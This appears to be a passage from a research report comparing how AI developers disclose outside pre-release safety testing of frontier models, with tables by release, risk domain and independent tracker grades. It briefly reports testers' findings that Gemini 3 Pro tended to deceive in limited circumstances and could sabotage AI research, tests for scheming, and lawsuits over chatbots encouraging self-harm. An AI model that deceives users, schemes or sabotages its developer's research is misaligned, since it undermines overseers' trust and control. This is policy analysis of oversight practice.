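The Future of Life Institute reports that Google's unnamed outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro also covered societal risk, and that some came from civil society organisations. The release therefore counts as "unnamed" in this domain too, and it is unclear which societal risks the testers examined. In July 2026, the institute reported that Google had since added manipulation to its safety framework.

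Zhipu identified only one of its testers, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government body. The academy evaluated "general safety issues", which could include harmful content or almost any other risk, so GLM-4.6 counts as "named only" at best. Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Max again have no documented outside tests.

### How much developers report

Reuel and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on who examines these harms. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. A vague mention scored 1, a concrete result with little explanation scored 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret scored 3.

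Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The table shows average scores for reports issued at release by developers that appear in both the published comparison and the sample used here.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Labour | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
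| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Zhipu | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Anthropic scores low here despite its long cards, which mostly cover other dangers. The Opus 4 card mentions that outside experts analyse the company's carbon footprint every year, but it doesn't give the result. Older models raise Meta's average considerably. The company reported bias tests in detail up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

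Across all developers, scores for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Bias reporting also declined, though it recovered in the last quarter studied. Ten interviews with developers suggest some reasons. One company interviewee said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content gets more attention, apparently because a toxic answer can embarrass the company that sells the model.

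The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably overstates how much more careful outside evaluators are than developers. The researchers found most third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper that reported nothing on bias was unlikely to be included in the bias comparison. A developer's report, however, scored zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a source describes a test, so a bad test can score well if it is fully described.

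Reuel and colleagues left out reports by the British institute, METR and Apollo because these covered subjects outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity. This fits the pattern in the cards, where the testers with the best access before release mostly work on other dangers. The British institute does list societal impacts among its priorities, so the pattern does not prove that these testers ignore societal harms. The study also cannot show how often outsiders test for these harms before release, because it sorted results by who published them. Microsoft's findings in the GPT-5 card, for example, would count as OpenAI's reporting.

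### Testing before or after release

Independent researchers may be better placed to study many of these harms once a model is public. Recognising a stereotype requires no secret knowledge. With an ordinary account, researchers can compare several companies' models, work in their own languages and publish without the developer's approval. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes that many experts regard outside evaluation of released systems as essential, even when companies invite testers in before release. OpenAI made a related point about GPT-4o, saying that defining emotional reliance on the model would take a more diverse population of users and independent studies.

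This argument is strong for bias and offensive content but weaker where a delay can do serious damage. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google face a growing number of lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. A study that appears a year after launch may describe a model that millions of people have already confided in. Researchers who repeatedly ask for harmful answers also risk losing their accounts.

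Some questions need data that only the developer has. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No outsider could have calculated these figures from a public account, and they are hard to estimate even for OpenAI. Among 10,000 users, a detector that caught everyone with signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag seven people correctly and about ten by mistake. A small change in the detector could therefore make the problem look much larger or smaller, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's choice of detector without seeing the conversations.

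A tester who has two weeks with an unreleased model can find out how it answers a person in crisis, but not whether people come to depend on it over a year. To study that, outside researchers would need access to usage data after launch, with protection for users' privacy. Environmental impact and labour conditions require disclosure more than testing, because testers can't learn from a model's answers how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned.

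## All releases side by side, including those with unnamed testers or none

This section combines the labels from the six domains in one table. The 27 releases are a small, non-random sample. Most are flagship models, just over half come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 17 came out in 2025.

An asterisk means the outside testers' findings appeared elsewhere but not in the system card. A question mark means another label would also be reasonable, often because the test may have come after release or because the evidence is a summary of the card or a company's survey answer. "No outsider" means no outside test is documented and it is unclear whether the company's own tests covered the domain, so the full label could be "internal only" or "none documented". A dash means the case has no label, not that nobody tested the model, and many of those cards may well describe outside tests.

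| Release | Year | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy | Scheming | Safeguards | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Reported? | Reported? | Reported | – | – | Reported |
| Claude 2 | 2023 | – | – | Named only? | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | Unnamed? | Unnamed? | – | – | Unnamed? | Unnamed? |
| Claude 3 | 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
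| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | – | – | Reported? | – | – | Reported? |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 2024 | Reported*? | Reported* | Reported* | – | Reported* | – |
| o1 | 2024 | Reported*? | Reported* | Reported* | Reported | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | None | None | None | None | None | None |
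| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | – | – | Reported? | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | – | – | Reported | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Unnamed? | Unnamed? | Internal | Unnamed? | Internal? | Unnamed? |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider |
| o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | Named only | Reported | Reported | Reported | Named only | Unnamed? |
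| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | Reported | Named only | Named only | Reported | Reported*? | Internal |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Internal | Internal | Internal? | Reported | Internal? | Internal? |
| GLM-4.6 | 2025 | No outsider | Unnamed? | No outsider | Unnamed? | No outsider | Named only? |
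| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider |
| Grok 4.1 | 2025 | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider | Internal | No outsider | Internal |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | Unnamed | Unnamed | Internal? | Unnamed | – | Unnamed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Named only | Internal? | – | Reported | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | – | Reported? | – | – | – | – |

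Most outside tests used an earlier version of the model than the one released, so the table does not mark which ones did. The CBRN labels for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 have question marks because the published results concern ordinary laboratory biology, not weapons.

### What the counts can support

Of the 162 cases, 96 have a label, and 28 of those labels are uncertain.

| | Reported | Named only | Unnamed | Internal only | None documented | No outsider | No label |
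|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Cyberattack | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Autonomy and AI research | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Scheming | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Safeguards | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Societal harms | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| **2023** (4 releases) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **2024** (6 releases) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
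| **2025** (17 releases) | 17 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 19 | 25 |
| **All** | 31 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 19 | 66 |

All 31 "reported" labels belong to OpenAI (21) or Anthropic (10), and GPT-5 is the only release with that label in every domain. All the cases for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 are blank, so the missing labels could change this pattern a little, but they would not change the 2025 results for Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3-Max.

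Autonomy has the most "reported" labels, partly because METR keeps a dated public list of its evaluations. For GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, autonomy is the only domain with a label. If we count every outside test, whether or not the tester is named, cyberattack comes first with 11 releases, followed by CBRN and autonomy with 10 each, scheming with 9, societal harms with 8 and safeguards with 5. The first four are too close to rank confidently. The low count for safeguards is more meaningful, though that domain also has the most missing labels.

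The yearly totals can't show whether outside testing became more common. Two-thirds of the cases from 2023 and 2024 have no label, and the labeled ones are mostly cases where an outside tester left a public record. The lack of "internal only" labels before 2025 results from this uneven labeling and isn't evidence of how companies behaved.

### Google's unnamed testers

Google accounts for 12 of the 15 "unnamed" labels. Its practice of not naming testers goes back to the first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), independent groups tested a December 2023 checkpoint of the largest model, Gemini Ultra, for CBRN, cyber and societal risks. Before launching Gemini Advanced, a consumer product, Google also had an agency recruit people with security backgrounds to try jailbreaks and prompt injection.

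For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google disclosed its outside testing in stages over five months.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Nothing; it released the model without a card |
| 16 April | Nothing specific; it published a short card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | It had used "third-party external testers" |
| Late June | Their subjects and some findings, in a technical report |
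| 29 August | Three names, given to a journalist |

These stages explain why the Future of Life Institute described the same model differently in July and November. For the July index, it stopped collecting evidence on 24 June and relied on the preview card, which mentioned outside testers only for CBRN. By November it could use the technical report and Google's survey answers, which covered four domains. Nothing suggests that Google added three domains of testing in between.

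The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also changes two labels. The outside group tested whether the model would deceive users about its actions, scheme to reach a goal, or sabotage other language models, so scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro is "unnamed" rather than "internal only", the label implied by the institute's summary. The summary lists this testing, one of its four subjects, as "autonomous systems", which sounds like METR's work on autonomy. Autonomy becomes "internal only" because Google ran the research-engineering tasks itself.

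Google told the groups to develop their own methods. The groups worked through AI Studio, Google's public developer platform, and could turn safety filters down or off only as far as the platform allowed. Unlike some of OpenAI's testers, they had no helpful-only version of the model.

Google published findings from outsiders again for Gemini 3 Pro, in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

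| Subject | Outside findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outside findings on Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Often accurate, but steps too general to help an attacker | Saved time for trained users; little or even negative value to others |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate, but not detailed enough to act on | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second of four levels |
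| Cyberattack | Much more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks; still weak on hard ones |
| Scheming | About as capable of scheming as other models | Substantial tendency to deceive in limited circumstances; better at sabotaging AI research, but inconsistent |
| Radicalisation and harm to democracy | None given | Few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts |

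The findings from Google's unnamed testers include radiological and nuclear risks, on which the US agency that works with Anthropic publishes nothing. OpenAI says that two government institutes tested o3 for biological risk but gives no result, so in this respect a reader learns more from Google's testers.

Google reported that the outside results for Gemini 3 Pro agreed with its own on CBRN, cyberattack and AI research, and that they "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". This could well be true, but it is also what a company would like to report. Only the testers could contradict it, and nobody can ask them whether the summary is fair because they are anonymous.

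The outside testers' finding on deception is the most useful result because it is unfavourable. Google's own experts agreed that the behaviour could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at hiding its actions and understanding its circumstances.

Google's report lists the test for sabotage of AI research under machine-learning research. The table lists it under scheming instead, because it measured whether the model could undermine its developer's work, and so marks autonomy "internal only". Autonomy would be marked "unnamed" if the table followed Google's headings.

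### The lawmakers' complaint

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. The press reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed it. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.

As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, the letter objected to the delay and to a card without "any substantive detail about external evaluations". It also criticised Google for refusing to confirm whether government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. The signatories asked Google to:

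- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a set timeline
- name every government agency and outside tester, with the dates of the tests

According to Nolan, Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the British institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

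Without that last detail, a reader of the general statement would assume that the institute had checked the model before its public release. Under the counting rule, the institute's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro does not count.

Google can partly defend not naming its outside testers, because the Seoul commitments do not explicitly require companies to identify them. The complaint about the report's timing is stronger. Tulsee Doshi, Google's product head for Gemini, said in early April that the model had no report because it was an "experimental" release, but Google had already offered it to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

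The disagreement over what counts as a release also affects the table. The outside groups tested Preview 05-06, whose name dates it to about 6 May, six weeks after the public first got Gemini 2.5 Pro but before the final version came out. The unnamed testers mentioned on 28 April must have used an earlier version, which Google has not identified. Under the lawmakers' definition of deployment, Gemini 2.5 Pro could lose all four of its "unnamed" labels.

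The August statement is the earliest disclosure of testers' names in these documents. Google published the names itself in November, when it launched Gemini 3. The launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, credits Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode with independent assessments and mentions early access for the British institute. Google DeepMind (2025) named the three firms again in December.

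In the safety report released with Gemini 3 Pro, Google still calls its outside testers "third party evaluator(s)". Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on the blog thezvi, was glad that Google published its safety results on release day this time, but did not see why it withheld the testers' names.

The names and the findings therefore appear in separate documents, and neither matches a tester to a domain. Apollo very probably did the work on scheming, since that is its speciality and the tests resemble its other tests. Accepting that inference would raise scheming for Gemini 3 Pro from "unnamed" to "reported", but the label stays at "unnamed" because readers should not have to guess who did the testing.

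### xAI's and Zhipu's changing answers

In mid-2025, when the Future of Life Institute's index assessed Grok 3, xAI told the institute that it had commissioned no outside test of the model covered by the survey. By November xAI had said that it had commissioned one for Grok 4, without naming the testers. The two answers do not conflict because they concern different models.

xAI's reported terms for its testers were better than most rivals'. The Future of Life Institute recorded that at least one tester had access for more than five weeks, compared with two to three weeks for OpenAI's testers. The most privileged access included a helpful-only model, and the final round used the same version that xAI released. The tests finished before xAI's staff used the model widely, whereas OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 finished after broad internal use.

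Grok 4 has dashes across its row because xAI disclosed neither the subjects nor the results of the tests. An outsider probably tested the model, but readers can't tell in which domain. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, and its card for Grok 4.1 specifies no outside testers, so its account of the Grok 4 tests rests on a single questionnaire.

Zhipu, now Z.ai, gave three different answers about outside testing in about a year. In mid-2025 it answered yes, but described only a plan to use evaluators it would not identify. In November it named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It also mentioned external evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack, without clearly attributing them to the academy. In 2026 it said it had commissioned no outside test of GLM-5.

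The British and American institutes are state bodies too, so the academy's link to the state does not disqualify it. But those institutes have published some results and confirmed their work with particular developers, while the only evidence here of the academy's test is a company's survey answer about "general safety issues".

In January 2026, two months after the institute published Zhipu's answer, Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they were "not aware of pre-deployment third-party testing of Chinese systems". The two statements can both be true, because a group of mostly Western researchers could be unaware of an unpublished test. But many of the co-authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo, so they would probably have heard of a substantial test by an established firm.

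Most likely, the Chinese academy ran some kind of general safety check on GLM-4.6, and no outsider examined it in much depth for the more dangerous capabilities. This inference is based on very little evidence, and all three of the model's labels for outside testing have question marks.

### Releases with no documented outside test

Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-Max and Grok 3 have no documented outside test before release in any domain. xAI confirmed this for the model it was asked about, while for the others there is no mention of a test. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but Nolan describes it as about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

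The lack of any mention of outside testing is weaker evidence that none took place for the Chinese developers than for Meta. The Future of Life Institute notes that voluntary disclosure is much less of a norm in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. A regulator or state laboratory could have examined R1 or Qwen3-Max without either company mentioning it in a technical report written for researchers.

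METR evaluated DeepSeek's R1 two months after its release, and CAISI, a US government institute, has since tested DeepSeek models too. Anyone can download R1, so these testers needed no permission and could examine it more freely than most outsiders can examine an unreleased OpenAI model. But they couldn't influence the decision to release it, and a company can't recall a model that people have already copied. Testing before release is therefore more useful for downloadable models, since it is the only chance to act on a bad result.

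Leading companies also release models that get little or no outside testing, and the sample mostly leaves these out. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Google's outside testing programme covers only its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and by mid-2025 it had not included any of the smaller, cheaper Flash models.

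Reserving scarce outside testers for the most capable models makes sense when the worry is a new capability, such as designing a pathogen. It works less well for testing safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to misuse. When Anthropic tested several of OpenAI's public models in summer 2025, GPT-4.1 was among those more willing to help with misuse. The sample here is mainly flagship models, so it probably makes outside testing look more common than it was across all these companies' releases.

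Even when a company publishes a safety report, it may do so late. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long answers, 22 days after releasing the tool. Google also published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model's release.

### The same comparison in mid-2026

By the summer of 2026, Google and Meta were naming their outside testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The next table uses evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026.

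| Model | Named outside testers | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | Cyberattack, scheming |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo, CAISI, UK institute | Biological weapons, cyberattack, scheming |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apollo, Irregular, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Biological weapons, cyberattack, scheming, safeguards |
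| Grok 4.1 | None specified | – |
| GLM-5 | None commissioned | – |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | – |

Meta changed the most, going from no documented outside tester for Llama 4 in April 2025 to eight named organisations for Muse Spark a year later. Four of them, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design, worked on biological risk. Their tasks included modelling threats, designing experiments and interpreting results, and some of that is advice, which would not count as an outside test. The other four had clearer roles. Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, HandshakeAI tried jailbreaks, Irregular covered cyberattack and Apollo covered scheming.

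Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark also finished before its own staff used the model widely. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 again finished after broad internal use. OpenAI also lists METR for work on AI research and loss of control, though that work was not directly on GPT-5.5.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the number of domains outsiders tested fell from five for Claude Opus 4 to two for Claude Opus 4.7, which had one named tester. METR's partnership with Anthropic on Opus 5.5 in September 2026 suggests that the decline was not permanent. Still, the number can fall from one model to the next, even at a company with a long record of outside testing.

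Google still did not say which of its testers covered which subjects. Manipulation of users was the only clearly societal harm on any of the four lists, and no company named an outside tester for bias or mental health.

OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.5 help explain the "named only" label. OpenAI said that some evaluators, such as the American and British government institutes, prefer to keep their full findings private, so a missing result is not always the developer's choice. OpenAI also said it had no financial ties to METR or the two institutes, but did not say this about Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio.

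New rules may have encouraged companies to disclose more. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same disclosure rule on outside evaluators as California's SB 53. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The state laws require companies to disclose only the extent of outsiders' involvement, so a company could still describe its testers without naming them, as Google did in 2025.

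## How independent trackers scored outside testing

Several independent groups grade AI companies on safety or openness. Their results can seem to conflict because the groups measure three different things: the tests outsiders performed, the tests companies disclosed, and the tests or audits companies promised.

Four trackers matter most here. AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, and had no funding or affiliation when it launched, according to *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, rated 12 companies' policies for handling severe risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much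 they disclose.

| Tracker | What it scores | Main evidence | Who scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Safety actions, by category | Public information | One author | The author's judgement |
| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators in six domains (2026) | Public documents and a company survey | Seven experts | Each expert decides |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Promises in safety frameworks | The text of the frameworks | SaferAI's researchers | Set in advance for 65 criteria |
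| Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) | Disclosure | Companies' own reports, or public information | University researchers | Indicators add up to a score out of 100 |

All four trackers work mainly from what companies publish or tell them, so even a score meant to reflect the tests performed depends partly on what a company chose to disclose.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman reported on AI Lab Watch in May 2024 that METR had apparently received no special access since the first half of 2023. He found only one recent case of a company giving a specialist evaluator early access, when Google DeepMind shared Gemini models with the British institute. Those models still had their safety training, and the testers could not fine-tune them.

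The table compares what each company had done by then with what it had put in writing.

| Developer | Early access for outside evaluators | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, for METR | Independent third parties would audit its evaluation scorecards |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, for METR | "External audits" appeared among its early thoughts on ASL-4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro, for unnamed groups that apparently included the British institute | It would "explore" how to involve third parties |

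OpenAI had also written in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important and that it would say more about them that year. Stein-Perlman believed it never did, apart from mentioning METR's work on GPT-4.

Stein-Perlman's finding covers only structured evaluations, because he did not consider red-teaming a substitute for them. He therefore wrote "currently nothing" for OpenAI in the same month that it launched GPT-4o, even though outside red-teamers had been testing that model. He doesn't say which domains the Gemini 1.5 Pro tests covered, so they can't be used to fill the blanks in that model's row of the main table.

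Anthropic had needed to assign staff to its work with METR. Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access might be hard to provide, but he did not see why it would be hard to let testers query the model through an ordinary interface, both as users would get it and without its safeguards. The finding was soon out of date, since by September METR was testing OpenAI's o1-preview before its release.

Stein-Perlman also scored the companies, and later rebuilt his scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked why, in that case, the site displayed so many numbers, and was told they were "much better than nothing".

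One category of the scorecard covers how well companies share information on incidents, risks and capabilities. In a July 2025 copy, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, and gave Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek nothing. These scores are a poor guide to how much outsiders tested. xAI scored more than twice as high as Google, although it had commissioned no outside test of Grok 3 and Google had used outsiders in four domains for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

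In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly failed to explain why their results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI, for example, ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models did not do well enough on professional-level puzzles. But its Deep Research tool solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not said what score would change its conclusion. Anthropic had described one set of biology questions as too easy to rule out danger in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude 4, it reported only that the models scored below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier view.

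He also thought that companies often failed to draw out their models' full abilities. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 in Anthropic's testing, while its predecessor had scored 0.51 in METR's. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google recalculated it to allow several attempts.

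These examples are good evidence that a company's own score can be far too low, and in two of the three, outsiders got the higher score. They don't show how common the problem is, because Stein-Perlman picked them by hand and thought there was too little public information for a systematic study. Anthropic had also noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's methods were weaker, but acknowledged that there might be a good reason.

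His critique leaves out scheming because the companies based their safety claims on capability tests. He was also unsure how much any of this mattered, since he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much.

AI Lab Watch is probably no longer maintained. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave 15 September 2025 as the date of the tracker's latest update. Stein-Perlman's companion site on companies' safety claims had not changed since 1 September 2025.

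### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing" indicator covers who the outside testers are, how much access they get and for how long, who pays them, and whether they can publish. The institute considers their independence in affiliation, choice of methods, access and freedom to publish.

The index doesn't score this indicator separately. It is one of six in the risk assessment domain. Two of the others, independent review of the company's tests and bug bounties, also involve outsiders. The remaining three cover which dangerous capabilities the company itself tests for, how it draws them out, and whether it runs uplift trials with people.

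Each expert reads the evidence and gives every company a single grade for the whole domain. In the institute's grading guide, a B allows for "limited external review" and a D means there was none. But each expert decides how much each indicator counts, so two experts could agree on every fact and still give different grades. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

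The institute sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, with six questions on outside testing. In 2026 it changed how it asks about independence. Companies now list all their outside testers and describe any financial, governance or commercial ties to each, so they no longer have to leave out paid testers. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey.

The table shows the risk assessment grades from the two latest editions. The last column uses the main table's labels to show the number of domains in which outsiders tested the model that the institute assessed in December 2025.

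| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Domains with outside tests (2025 model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (3.18) | C+ | 1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C+ | 6 (GPT-5) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.68) | C+ | 4, uncertain (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D+ (1.50) | F | 3, uncertain (GLM-4.6) |
| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ | 0 (Llama 4) |
| xAI | D (1.18) | D- | Unknown (Grok 4) |
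| DeepSeek | D (1.00) | F | 0 (R1) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (1.00) | F | 0 (Qwen3-Max) |

In December 2025 Anthropic received the highest score, though it had outside tests in only one risk domain. OpenAI had them in all six and came second. The score is therefore a poor measure of outside testing, though it may be a fair measure of risk assessment as a whole. Reviewers praised OpenAI for covering more risks and Anthropic for its relatively extensive bug bounty.

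By July 2026 the order had changed. The Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI "now leads in Risk Assessment", partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", although the top three companies all received a C+. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, so OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4 points. This edition gives no numerical scores for individual domains, so readers can't calculate the exact lead.

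Small differences in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, just below the boundary for a C+. The July report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in the table and C+ in the text.

Anthropic's risk assessment score fell much more, by almost half a point or more. It is hard to say how much of this reflects worse practice, because the companies had new models and the panel had lost two members and gained one. Zhipu's fall is easier to explain. In 2025 reviewers credited it for outside evaluations it described in the survey, and in 2026 it said it had commissioned none.

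Disclosure can also count against a company. Reviewers in 2026 criticised OpenAI and Google for paying their outside testers, which both companies had disclosed. Anthropic and Meta had not said whether they had financial ties to theirs. The reviewers' report also says that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside tests finished before a model was widely used inside the company, but the report's evidence sheet includes an answer for Meta.

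The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Its evidence sheets are more useful than its grades for finding out which risks outsiders tested, because they list who tested each model and on what subjects.

### SaferAI's ratings of promises

SaferAI rates only the commitments in a company's safety framework. It gives no credit for an outside test unless the framework promises such tests, and it can give credit for promised tests that have not yet happened. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they score whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is.

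The researchers adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers say such low scores may be natural for a young field.

The ratings also include a "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best commitment on each criterion from any of the twelve companies.

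| Dimension | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The average of the four ceilings is (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 53.75, which rounds to the published total of 54%, so each dimension apparently counts for a quarter of the score. Each of the 65 criteria is worth about 1.5 points out of 100 on average, so even a firm promise to let outsiders repeat the company's tests would probably change the total very little.

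Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely missing. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they involved even an internal auditor. Companies also tended to qualify important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show that they broke a promise. This vague wording matters more now that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

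The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks are partly based on SaferAI's work. The institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI in 2025, and in 2026 it also used SaferAI's evidence. Its own panel decided the grades, so they could still differ from SaferAI's ratings. But when both rank Anthropic's framework first, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent studies.

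### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose across the whole process of making and selling a model. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build the model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data and nine on computing power, so outside testing is only a small part of the score. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history. That is good evidence of openness, but it is little help in judging whether outsiders tested IBM's models for dangerous capabilities.

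Wan and colleagues found that companies usually tested their leading models extensively, but most reports had too little detail for anyone to reproduce the results. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

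The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used in training.

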